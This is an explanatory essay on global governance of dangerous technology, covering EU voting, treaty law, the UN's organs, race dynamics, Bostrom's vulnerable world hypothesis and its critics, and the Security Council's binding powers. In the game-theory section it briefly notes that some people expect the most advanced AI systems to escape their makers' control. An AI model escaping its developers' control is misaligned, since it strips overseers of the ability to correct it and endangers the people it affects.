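# Global governance of technology from above: the case for it, its design, and the record of the United Nations

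## What global governance means and how the United Nations is built

Global governance means the rules and institutions that shape conduct across borders, with or without a world government. It includes the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the standards that let airliners fly between countries, and the information that police forces share through Interpol. Technology has been among its hardest subjects since 1945, because some inventions can hurt people far from whoever built them. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, but engineered viruses, gases that thin the ozone layer and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence have also led people to call for a body above the nation state that could set and enforce limits. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that the same reactor, laboratory or data centre can serve civilian ends and military or harmful ones. A complete ban would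 lose the benefits, and any rule short of a ban needs someone to monitor how people use the technology.

Global governance differs from world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as all humankind under one common political authority. No such authority exists. *Our Global Neighborhood*, a 1995 report by an international panel called the Commission on Global Governance, treats governance as all the ways in which people and institutions, public or private, run their common affairs, and adds that this implies neither world government nor a world federation. Benedict (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Global Governance*, explains the difference through force. A national government has a monopoly of legitimate force, which rests on a social contract in which citizens give up some of their rights in return for protection and order. Nobody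 holds that monopoly over the world, and the world's people have made no such contract with any institution. Where cross-border rules work, they do so through money, reputation, shared expectations and occasional threats.

### Four kinds of authority

An intergovernmental body needs the consent of the states its decisions bind. NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, is one example. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up all the others. A supranational body can bind a member state to a decision that the state did not consent to, because the state accepted when it joined that it might lose votes. The European Union is the main example.

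A second pair of terms describes how many authorities make the rules. Regulation is top-down when one central authority sets rules for everyone below it, as the EU does with REACH, its single law on chemical safety. Polycentric governance is regulation by many overlapping authorities, with no single one above the rest. World finance works this way. Central bankers meet in the Basel Committee, while securities regulators and insurance supervisors each have their own international association. They agree on common rules in memoranda, and each regulator can then bring the rules into domestic law without a treaty.

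Benedict notes that such networks can move faster than formal negotiation, but that overlap causes problems. The United States and the EU fought over bananas for a decade, partly because three sets of rules applied: the EU's own, those of the World Trade Organization, and those of a trade convention between Europe and developing countries. May (2013), writing as an anarchist in *From World Government to World Governance*, argues more generally that rules for the whole world need not come from a hierarchy, since people can also build them from below.

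### The European Union as a supranational body

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation by qualified majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a proposal passes when at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. Counting population makes this a form of weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more than others'. Blocking a law takes at least four states, and an abstention counts as a vote against.

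An EU regulation can become law without any national parliament acting first. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) describes a regulation as "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". People and companies can rely on it in ordinary national courts, as EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains. A directive is looser, since it fixes the result but leaves each state to choose the means. Some states have also negotiated opt-outs from certain policy areas, so not all EU law applies in every state.

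On 26 January 2026, ministers used this power against governments that cared a great deal about the outcome. They approved a ban on Russian gas that ends imports of liquefied gas by the end of 2026 and pipeline gas by the autumn of 2027 (Jones 2026, *EU agrees on complete ban of Russian gas imports by 2027*). Hungary and Slovakia, both heavily dependent on Russian energy, voted against it. S&P Global reports that 24 states voted in favour and Bulgaria abstained, so three states withheld support, one short of the four needed to block the ban. The penalties fall directly on people and firms. The maximum fine must be at least €2.5 million for an individual and €40 million for a company, with alternatives tied to the company's turnover or the size of the deal (Eunews 2026).

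The outvoted states went to court, which is the remedy the EU offers them. According to UNN's *Hungary sues over ban on Russian gas imports*, Hungary argues that a ban of this kind is really a sanction, that sanctions need unanimity, and that the EU's treaties leave each state to choose its own energy suppliers. Slovakia also sued, and both suits were still pending on 11 November 2026, according to *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026), from the Russian business wire ПРАЙМ. Two months earlier, Euronews reported in *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) that Hungary had lost a separate case over the use of frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine.

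Hungary disputes whether governments had given majorities power over this subject, not whether a majority can bind a minority. Any supranational body over technology would face the same kind of dispute over the limits of its authority, and would need a court or something like one to settle it. A member could also leave altogether, as the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state gets out

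Elsewhere, a rule usually binds a government because that government accepted it in a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), drafted by a UN body of legal experts, sets out the procedure for accepting one. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty database entry, notes that the Convention largely wrote down customary law, the rules that states already followed as obligations. Much of it therefore matters even to states that never joined.

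Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule. Adoption does not bind any state, and signature usually doesn't either. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses only willingness to continue the process. In the meantime, however, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

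A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. To do this, it hands over a formal document, normally to a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratifying. After ratifying or acceding, a state becomes a party once the treaty is in force for it. It must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

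Consent limits a treaty in several ways that matter for dangerous technology:

- A treaty creates no obligations for a state that stays out, unless a rule in it hardens into custom.
- A state may join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.
- By default, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If most parties tighten the rules after a new invention, the rest can stay on the old text.
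- A treaty is void if one side extracted it by the unlawful threat or use of force. The article on this covers force alone, so trade pressure falls outside its wording.

A party can leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no clause on leaving, the Vienna Convention does not allow withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that withdraws on either of these grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

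The Convention's remedies for cheating are fairly weak. After a serious breach, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party that the breach hits especially hard can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any of them can stop performing its obligations. Disarmament treaties are the natural example of this last case, but there the remedy only frees the honest parties to build the weapon too. Drafters who wanted a stronger remedy had to write it into the treaty themselves.

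### The parts of the United Nations

The UN rests on a treaty of this kind, the United Nations Charter, which governments signed in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The UN now has 193 member states, but it is not a government. It has no standing army or police force, and its peacekeepers are soldiers and police that member states lend, according to the United Nations' *The Essential UN*. It cannot tax anyone, but its members have a legal duty to pay the bills it sends them, as UN Peacekeeping's *How we are funded* explains for the peacekeeping share. UN Geneva's *The work of the UN* says that the organisation cannot act as a "world police" or work without its members' agreement.

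"The UN" is also several bodies with very different powers, and much confusion about what it can do comes from treating them as one.

Every member has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting. The Assembly can discuss almost anything within the Charter, but it can mostly only make recommendations to governments. While the Security Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Assembly's firm powers are over the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among members, and can create new bodies under itself, as it did in August 2025 with a scientific panel on AI.

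The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to peace, it can order them to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties with a state, and it can authorise military force. These obligations override those under any other treaty. Article 26 also made the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

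In the terms above, the Council is a supranational body for 188 of the UN's members, since it can bind them against their will and most of them have no seat when it does. For the five permanent members it works as an intergovernmental body. The Charter's rules on amendment and expulsion divide the members in the same way. An amendment binds every member, including those that voted against it, once two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, have ratified it. The UN used this procedure in the 1960s to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. The Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, so each of the five can block its own expulsion.

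The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by a Secretary-General whom the General Assembly appoints on the Security Council's recommendation. Its officials may not take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, appeal to governments and publicise problems, but cannot make rules for states. The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which decides whether to act.

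Specialised agencies are less closely tied to the UN. An agency such as the World Health Organization or the International Civil Aviation Organization has its own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement links it to the UN. The General Assembly can examine an agency's administrative budget and make recommendations, but cannot give it orders. Some bodies created by separate treaties are not specialised agencies and have even looser ties to the UN. They include the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Governments that want a new regulator can therefore create one alongside the UN and give it stronger powers than the Assembly has.

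Parts of the UN can also perform very differently within a single field. Benedict, writing in 2015, before the Paris climate agreement, judged that decades of UN conferences had failed to commit states to cutting carbon emissions, but that the UN-backed panel of scientists that reports on the climate had been very successful. Gathering evidence required much less of governments than cutting emissions did.

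### Five questions for any international regulator

Founding documents tend to be generous about aims and brief about powers. Five questions get at the powers.

1. Whom do the rules bind? A treaty reaches only its parties, and it usually reaches a company only through the law of some state. If the country or firm with the most dangerous technology stays outside, the rules may achieve little.
2. Who decides? The answer may be all members together, a majority, a weighted vote, or a few states with a veto, and it can differ between making a rule and applying it.
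3. Who checks compliance? This is verification: finding out, by inspection or other evidence, whether a party keeps its commitments. The Charter set up no standing inspectorate for weapons or anything else, so each treaty has had to create its own or go without.
4. Who penalises breaches? Enforcement means imposing a cost on a party that breaks its commitments. A body can be good at catching cheats and have no power to punish them.
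5. What restrains the body and its strongest members? A check on power is any arrangement by which one actor can block, expose, defund or remove another that abuses its position. Courts, budgets, elections and the right to leave can all serve.

The last question has two parts, and an arrangement that solves one can make the other worse. For example, the veto stops the Security Council from using its powers against any of the five permanent members, which also leaves it unable to restrain them.

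## The argument for a global authority, and the danger of creating one

The usual case for a global authority over dangerous technology rests on four claims. Some technologies can hurt people far outside the country that develops them. Rival states race to build them even when they would all gain from restraint. National law cannot prevent this, least of all in the strongest states. And binding international rules can change what states and companies do. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and someone who accepts all four still has to decide whether the authority would be more dangerous than the technologies it governs.

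### Harm that crosses borders

In 1954 the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Its scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this error with an earlier calculation, in which scientists correctly predicted that the first atomic test would not set the atmosphere on fire. If that calculation had been the wrong one, a decision by a few officials in one country would have killed people in every country.

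Harm can also cross borders when someone seeks out the country with the weakest rules. Companies now make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to build a dangerous virus unless the company screens its orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, notes that a supplier in any country without screening rules can become a safe haven for people who want to do this. People in countries with excellent laws would still be exposed.

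This claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself justify a global authority. Many harms cross only one border, and the two neighbours can settle them between themselves. A global authority starts to make sense only where the possible harm is very large and affects too many countries for the victims to bargain with whoever caused it.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two rival states can each hold back from a dangerous technology or race to build it. The table shows both states' payoffs for each outcome, with state A's first.

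| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. This happens even though neither has misunderstood anything, and a mutual promise doesn't help, since each side gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

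An authority can change the outcome by making the penalty for racing larger than the gain from it. With a penalty of 2, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing against another racer is worth −1 instead of 1. Restraint is then the better choice in both columns. The penalty need not come from a world government. The treaty that protects the ozone layer, for example, used trade restrictions.

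Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, even though both sides accepted that the danger was real and, by his account, getting rid of all or most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. He adds that a race to build machine superintelligence could create a similar trap. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take more risk.

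The strength of the argument depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the technology might destroy the winner too. Each state then does best to hold back if the other does, and two states that trust each other can both keep holding back. They may still both end up racing, since a state that expects the other to race is better off racing as well. In that case, inspectors could give each state the assurance it lacks, without any power to punish. Much of the disagreement about an AI treaty is about which numbers are right. People who expect the most advanced systems to escape their makers' control put a lower value on winning the race than people who expect the winner to gain a lasting military lead.

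Rivals also meet more than once. Suppose A values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and that if A ever cheats, B will race in every later year. Restraint gives A 3 every year. Cheating gives it 4 that year and 1 in every year after. Restraint is at least as good for A if 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* is at least one third. So fairly patient states can hold each other to a bargain without an authority above them.

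That requires B to notice the cheating and be able to respond. Missile submarines gave both superpowers the ability to respond by the mid-1960s, because neither could expect to find and sink the other's fleet in a first attack. Nuclear strategists widely credit this change with making the standoff more stable, and no international body had to enforce that stability. Bostrom replies that the technology happened to favor stability. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have come out nearly unscathed, and fear alone might have started the war.

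### Where national law stops

A government can order only its own laboratories to stop. In the table, a law that makes only A hold back lowers A's payoff from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 1 to 4. Governments that see the problem this way will hesitate to pass such a law, however much they worry about the technology.

Most governments have no laboratory of that kind to regulate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the UN General Assembly created, reports that in 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15 per cent and all other countries together 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91 per cent of all notable models came from private firms. Leading developers have begun to restrict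 the release of models that pass a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves, without a standard evaluation or outside check.

Other governments do have some hold over these firms. For example, anyone who puts a high-risk AI system on the European Union's market will have to report serious incidents. A regulator of a rich market can impose such rules on a foreign company as long as the company wants to sell there. It has much less hold over a model that a company uses only internally.

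The same figures could support the opposite conclusion. If two countries hold 90 per cent of the computing power, two national laws and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the field, and a body with 193 members would add little. But these are the two states that outsiders are least able to compel, and both hold a veto in the Security Council. An authority they refused to join would reach only a tenth of the computing power in the figures. The figures also cover only known machines, and they bear more on who can train the largest models than on who can misuse one. After publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a developer can't monitor what people do with the copies. Rules on use would therefore need many more governments than rules on training, which might need only a few.

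### Whether treaties change what states do

The claim that binding rules change conduct has been tested most directly and has fared worst. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. They pooled 199 estimates for 53 treaties from 82 of the better studies. Because the studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

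Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the team found no measurable effect overall, and some results were the opposite of what was intended. In the policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore the text. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

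The team also compared the effects of complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement procedures in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had listed enforcement in advance among the subgroups to examine. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier adds that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. A likely reason is that trade agreements partly enforce themselves. A country that shuts out its partners' goods can expect them to shut out its own, but a government that mistreats its citizens faces no similar loss.

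Effects also tended to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because each additional government needs some concession before it will agree. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects were largest when researchers measured from the signing of a treaty. Hoffman reports, in a summary for Democracy Without Borders, that they were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force. This is hard to reconcile with the view that treaties work by binding states, since signature usually doesn't bind a state and entry into force does. The team credits the negotiations, in which officials absorb new norms. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

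The study does not prove that treaties are useless. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties. A z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect in a huge data set can have a higher z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Countries also choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to separate what a treaty caused from what its members would have done anyway. The team rated only 2 of the 82 studies at serious risk of bias, but this kind of confounding and missing data were the most common weaknesses. Security treaties are especially hard to assess because they succeed by preventing wars and keeping weapons from being built.

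Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence for enforcement is weaker than that advice suggests. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already mean to comply, so treaties with penalties may do better partly because of who joins them. The finding about oversight and transparency also needs care, because many oversight bodies mainly read reports that governments write about themselves. We can infer little from the failure of that method about inspectors who can enter a factory.

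The record of environmental treaties has hardly improved since 2022. Talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 for the second time, after 12 days without progress on the text. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary in which two scholars, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, see this as part of a wider "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and decisions but very little effect. Supporters of a global authority over technology can fairly argue that these failures are a reason to create something stronger than an ordinary treaty, but they can't also cite the record of ordinary treaties as evidence that it would work.

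### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom argues for such a stronger authority by asking what would happen if humanity were unlucky in what it invents. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn, and he thinks it has avoided a black one through luck rather than particularly wise policies.

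Bostrom's thought experiment begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The US government might ban nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason, officials would leak it and foreign scientists would discover the method themselves. Governments would then try to confiscate glass and batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, some people would still destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity, and the surviving states would turn to informants,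 house raids and executions on the spot.

He draws from this his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing grave crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of world population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

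He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this, and they call for different remedies:

- Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups, as with the glass and the battery. The remedy is policing that stops them before they act.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to use a weapon, as when whoever strikes first wins. The remedy is an authority above those states.
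- Very many people each do a little damage that adds up, as with a far worse version of global warming. States can police their own people, but something must make every state do it.
- A technology carries a hidden flaw, and even careful, well-coordinated people would go ahead with it. More caution may help here, if everyone exercises it.

Bostrom also considers less drastic ways to protect the world. He argues that stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the dangerous branches and speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but may only buy time. Changing people's motives would do little against weapons that individuals can use, because one person whose motives didn't change might be enough to destroy civilisation. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to do so would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

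The remaining options are policing and global governance of a kind that has never existed. For policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software screens the feed, and officers in monitoring stations examine anything suspicious and can send the police or a drone. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For governance, an international authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or could keep an arsenal in case someone cheated. A state that refused to watch its citizens closely, even out of respect for their constitutional right to privacy, would be a danger to everyone. The authority would not have to be one that others regard as legitimate, since one dominant superpower able to impose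 safety in an emergency would be enough.

Bostrom does not recommend building any of this outright. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. Readers often miss these qualifications. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in one case, a pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious release. The commenter is right to warn against caricature, but makes the argument look narrower than it is. Bostrom also says that any general protection against weapons that individuals can use would need worldwide surveillance, and that the time between discovery and disaster might be days or hours. That would be too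 little time to build the system, so if he is right, the case for having it ready applies before anyone knows whether the dangerous invention exists.

The argument is most open to attack on timing. Bostrom himself suggests that there may be early signs that a technology is dangerous, and most of the dangerous technologies so far have shown some. Where such signs exist, governments can regulate particular laboratories, materials and machines as the danger appears. His own practical first steps are modest and include background checks for certain laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

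### What could go wrong with one authority

Even a surveillance system on standby would carry a risk that Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might activate it even if its builders never intended to. He also grants that a world authority would be a single point of failure. If an ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow experiments that could show people a better way.

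Immanuel Kant had a similar worry. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he accepted that reason points towards a world republic, but he expected states to refuse it and proposed a league of free states instead. He preferred separate states to their fusion under one overgrown power because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He argued that a "soulless despotism" would crush what was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. That collapse depended on a government's inability to keep watch over a vast territory. Cameras and software that can examine everyone's behaviour would remove much of that weakness, so a modern world despotism might not collapse.

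The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this possibility in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. Germany's fell in war, and the Soviet Union's and China's softened after their founding generation of leaders died. Caplan gives much weight to the influence of other countries. Soviet and Chinese leaders, and some of their citizens, could see freer countries growing richer and stronger. A single world government would have no rival to defeat it in war, and its leaders and citizens would have no freer country to compare it with.

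Caplan guesses, by his own admission, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall at all. The individual figures deserve little trust, but the 250-fold gap between the last two shows how much of the danger he attributes to political unification. His argument is much weaker against a body that regulates one technology and leaves 193 governments in place.

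An outside world also matters because it makes exit possible. People flee bad governments, companies move, and states leave organisations. Each departure hurts the government or organisation left behind and gives it a reason to behave. Yet a state that could leave an authority over nuclear or biological weapons at any time could leave in order to build them, so a free right of exit weakens a ban. As a compromise, most treaties require a notice period before withdrawal, which gives the other members some time to react.

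Separate governments also make mistakes easier to see. The UN panel reports that employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Researchers can ask what Denmark did differently. If every country had followed the same labour rules, they would have had no such comparison, and could have mistaken the effects of a bad rule for effects of the technology.

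Supporters of a global authority can reply that it needs power over only a few extreme dangers, and Bostrom confines his argument to such dangers. But this limit would be easier to write into a charter than to enforce. An authority that could take nuclear weapons from the United States or Russia against their will would have to be stronger than either, and it could use that strength for other purposes.

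### Restraint without a world ruler

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that ending lawless rivalry doesn't require a ruler. He draws on a long tradition of republican thought that treated both anarchy and unchecked rule as threats to people's safety. Between them he places negarchy, an order in which the members restrain one another and none of them, including the central authority, can dominate the rest. His leading example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up their independence in foreign affairs and submitted their disputes to common institutions, but the federal government had only a small army, the states kept militias, and power was split many ways.

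Deudney thinks the right size for such a union depends on how badly people can hurt each other. When armies marched on foot, a region could be enough. Nuclear weapons can destroy distant countries within an hour, so mutual restraint now has to cover the world. Deudney therefore accepts the first half of Bostrom's case, but he rejects a dominant superpower or a centralised world state as the solution. Arms control agreements that limit each side's forces and open them to the other's inspection are closer to what he has in mind.

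The American union, his example, broke down over slavery, and the civil war that followed produced a much more powerful central government. Mutual restraint may also be hard to sustain when one member can suddenly get far ahead, as people fear some new technologies will allow.

Deudney's order still depends on strong states accepting limits, and G. John Ikenberry tries to explain why they sometimes do. In *After Victory* (2001) he compares the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a great war has an enormous lead, which it knows may not last. It can exploit that lead, or it can bind itself to common institutions and get other states to accept rules that will still favour it after the lead shrinks. Weaker states agree because the institutions also make it harder for the leader to bully or abandon them. The United States did this most fully after 1945, when it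 helped found the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO. Ikenberry argues that democracies can make more believable promises of restraint, because foreigners can watch and influence their internal debates.

His theory predicts that the leading state in a technology will be most willing to accept limits when it has a large lead and expects to lose it. If American officials thought that China would soon catch up in AI, they would have reason to seek common rules while they were still ahead. If they expected the lead to grow or become decisive, they would have little to gain from the bargain. Strong states also tend to receive a privileged position in return for their consent, and the clearest example is the veto in the Security Council.

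### Seven forms of accountability

Strong states and international bodies can both abuse their power, and there is no world electorate to vote them out. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane ask what could take its place in "Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (2005). By accountability they mean that some actors have the right to judge others by a set of standards and to impose a cost on those who fall short. They identify seven mechanisms that already operate between countries:

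- **Hierarchical:** a superior can remove or discipline a subordinate within the same organisation.
- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another, as member governments oversee the World Bank.
- **Fiscal:** those who provide the money can demand accounts and withhold funds.
- **Legal:** officials and organisations must defend their actions under formal rules, in a court or something similar.
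- **Market:** investors and customers can take their money elsewhere.
- **Peer:** comparable organisations judge one another's work and may stop cooperating with a poor performer.
- **Public reputational:** a wider audience thinks less of the offender, which can also set off the other mechanisms.

The list is a useful answer to the claim that a global body must be either democratic or unaccountable. A technology regulator could face several of these mechanisms at once if its board could dismiss its director, its members controlled its budget and a court heard complaints from companies. But a monopoly weakens some of the mechanisms. Market pressure does nothing if nobody can choose another regulator. Fiscal pressure stops working if the body raises its own revenue, and otherwise it gives the largest contributors the most influence, whether or not they are the ones with a just complaint.

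Strong states are harder to restrain by any of these means. They have no superior to dismiss them, can ignore most courts, and tend to fund the organisations that might criticise them. Reputation, peers and markets still restrain them somewhat. Designers of a new authority can therefore do quite a lot to restrain its officials, but much less to stop a powerful member from using the authority for its own ends.

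### Many centres instead of one

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, disputed the assumption, which underlies the two-state table, that only an outside ruler can rescue the players. For *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and water. Villagers in the Swiss Alps and Japan, and farmers on Spanish irrigation canals, had managed such shared resources for centuries. They made their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders with penalties that began small and rose for repeat offences. She also described communities that failed, and did not think local control always works.

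Ostrom's objection to a central authority concerns information. In the example of the two rival states, an authority might impose a penalty of 2 for racing, with probability *p* of catching a state that races and probability *q* of wrongly punishing one that holds back. Against a restrained rival, restraint is then worth 3 − 2*q* and racing 4 − 2*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half, and the same condition holds against a rival that races. An authority that judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, so that *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.3, does not meet this condition, and both states keep racing and being fined. It has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Ostrom finds the same threshold in a similar game with herders on a shared pasture. A heavier penalty lowers the accuracy required, but it also makes each wrongful punishment worse and requires a more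 powerful authority.

Herders' arrangements work partly because herders can see one another's animals. Governments can't see into one another's laboratories as easily, which weakens the analogy between pastures and technology. For some technologies, governments can see more through satellites, trade records or mutual inspection.

Ostrom later argued in "A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change" (2009) that cities, regions, companies and national governments need not wait for a single global treaty. Each could cut emissions for its own reasons, such as cleaner air and lower bills, and others could copy what worked. Polycentric governance preserves the competing experiments that a world authority might end, and no one can capture all of it at once. She also acknowledged that some participants would free-ride on the efforts of others, rules would conflict, and polluting activity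 could move to wherever the rules were loosest.

That last problem is tolerable for carbon emissions, because a tonne cut in one city still helps even if a factory elsewhere escapes regulation. It is far more serious when one person could use a technology to kill millions. If 40 countries screen orders for synthetic DNA and one does not, someone who wants to build a virus can order the DNA from that country.

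## The Security Council's binding powers, the veto and the UN's money

The Security Council already has the legal power to require that last country to screen its DNA orders. In 2004 it used its binding powers on a closely related subject, ordering all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. But any permanent member can veto such an order, and an order achieves little unless governments carry it out and pay for the work.

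### Chapter VII

Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's strongest powers. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41, which in practice include arms embargoes and the freezing of bank accounts. Article 42 allows military action only if sanctions have failed or would be inadequate. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council can mostly only make recommendations.

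The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council decides case by case what counts as one. It has applied the phrase to civil wars, to terrorism and, in 2014, to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Nothing in the text would stop it from doing the same for a new technology.

The drafters expected members to put troops at the Council's disposal through agreements under Article 43. No government has ever made one, so the Council authorises willing states to fight instead, as it did before a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. It now uses sanctions far more often than force, but *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, counts only two sanctions regimes in the whole Cold War, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. The Council's members now agree on little, but they can still adopt sanctions. On 30 November 2026 the Council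 voted unanimously to renew sanctions on the Somali armed group al-Shabaab, and it again allowed navies to stop and search ships suspected of smuggling weapons, according to Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia* (2026).

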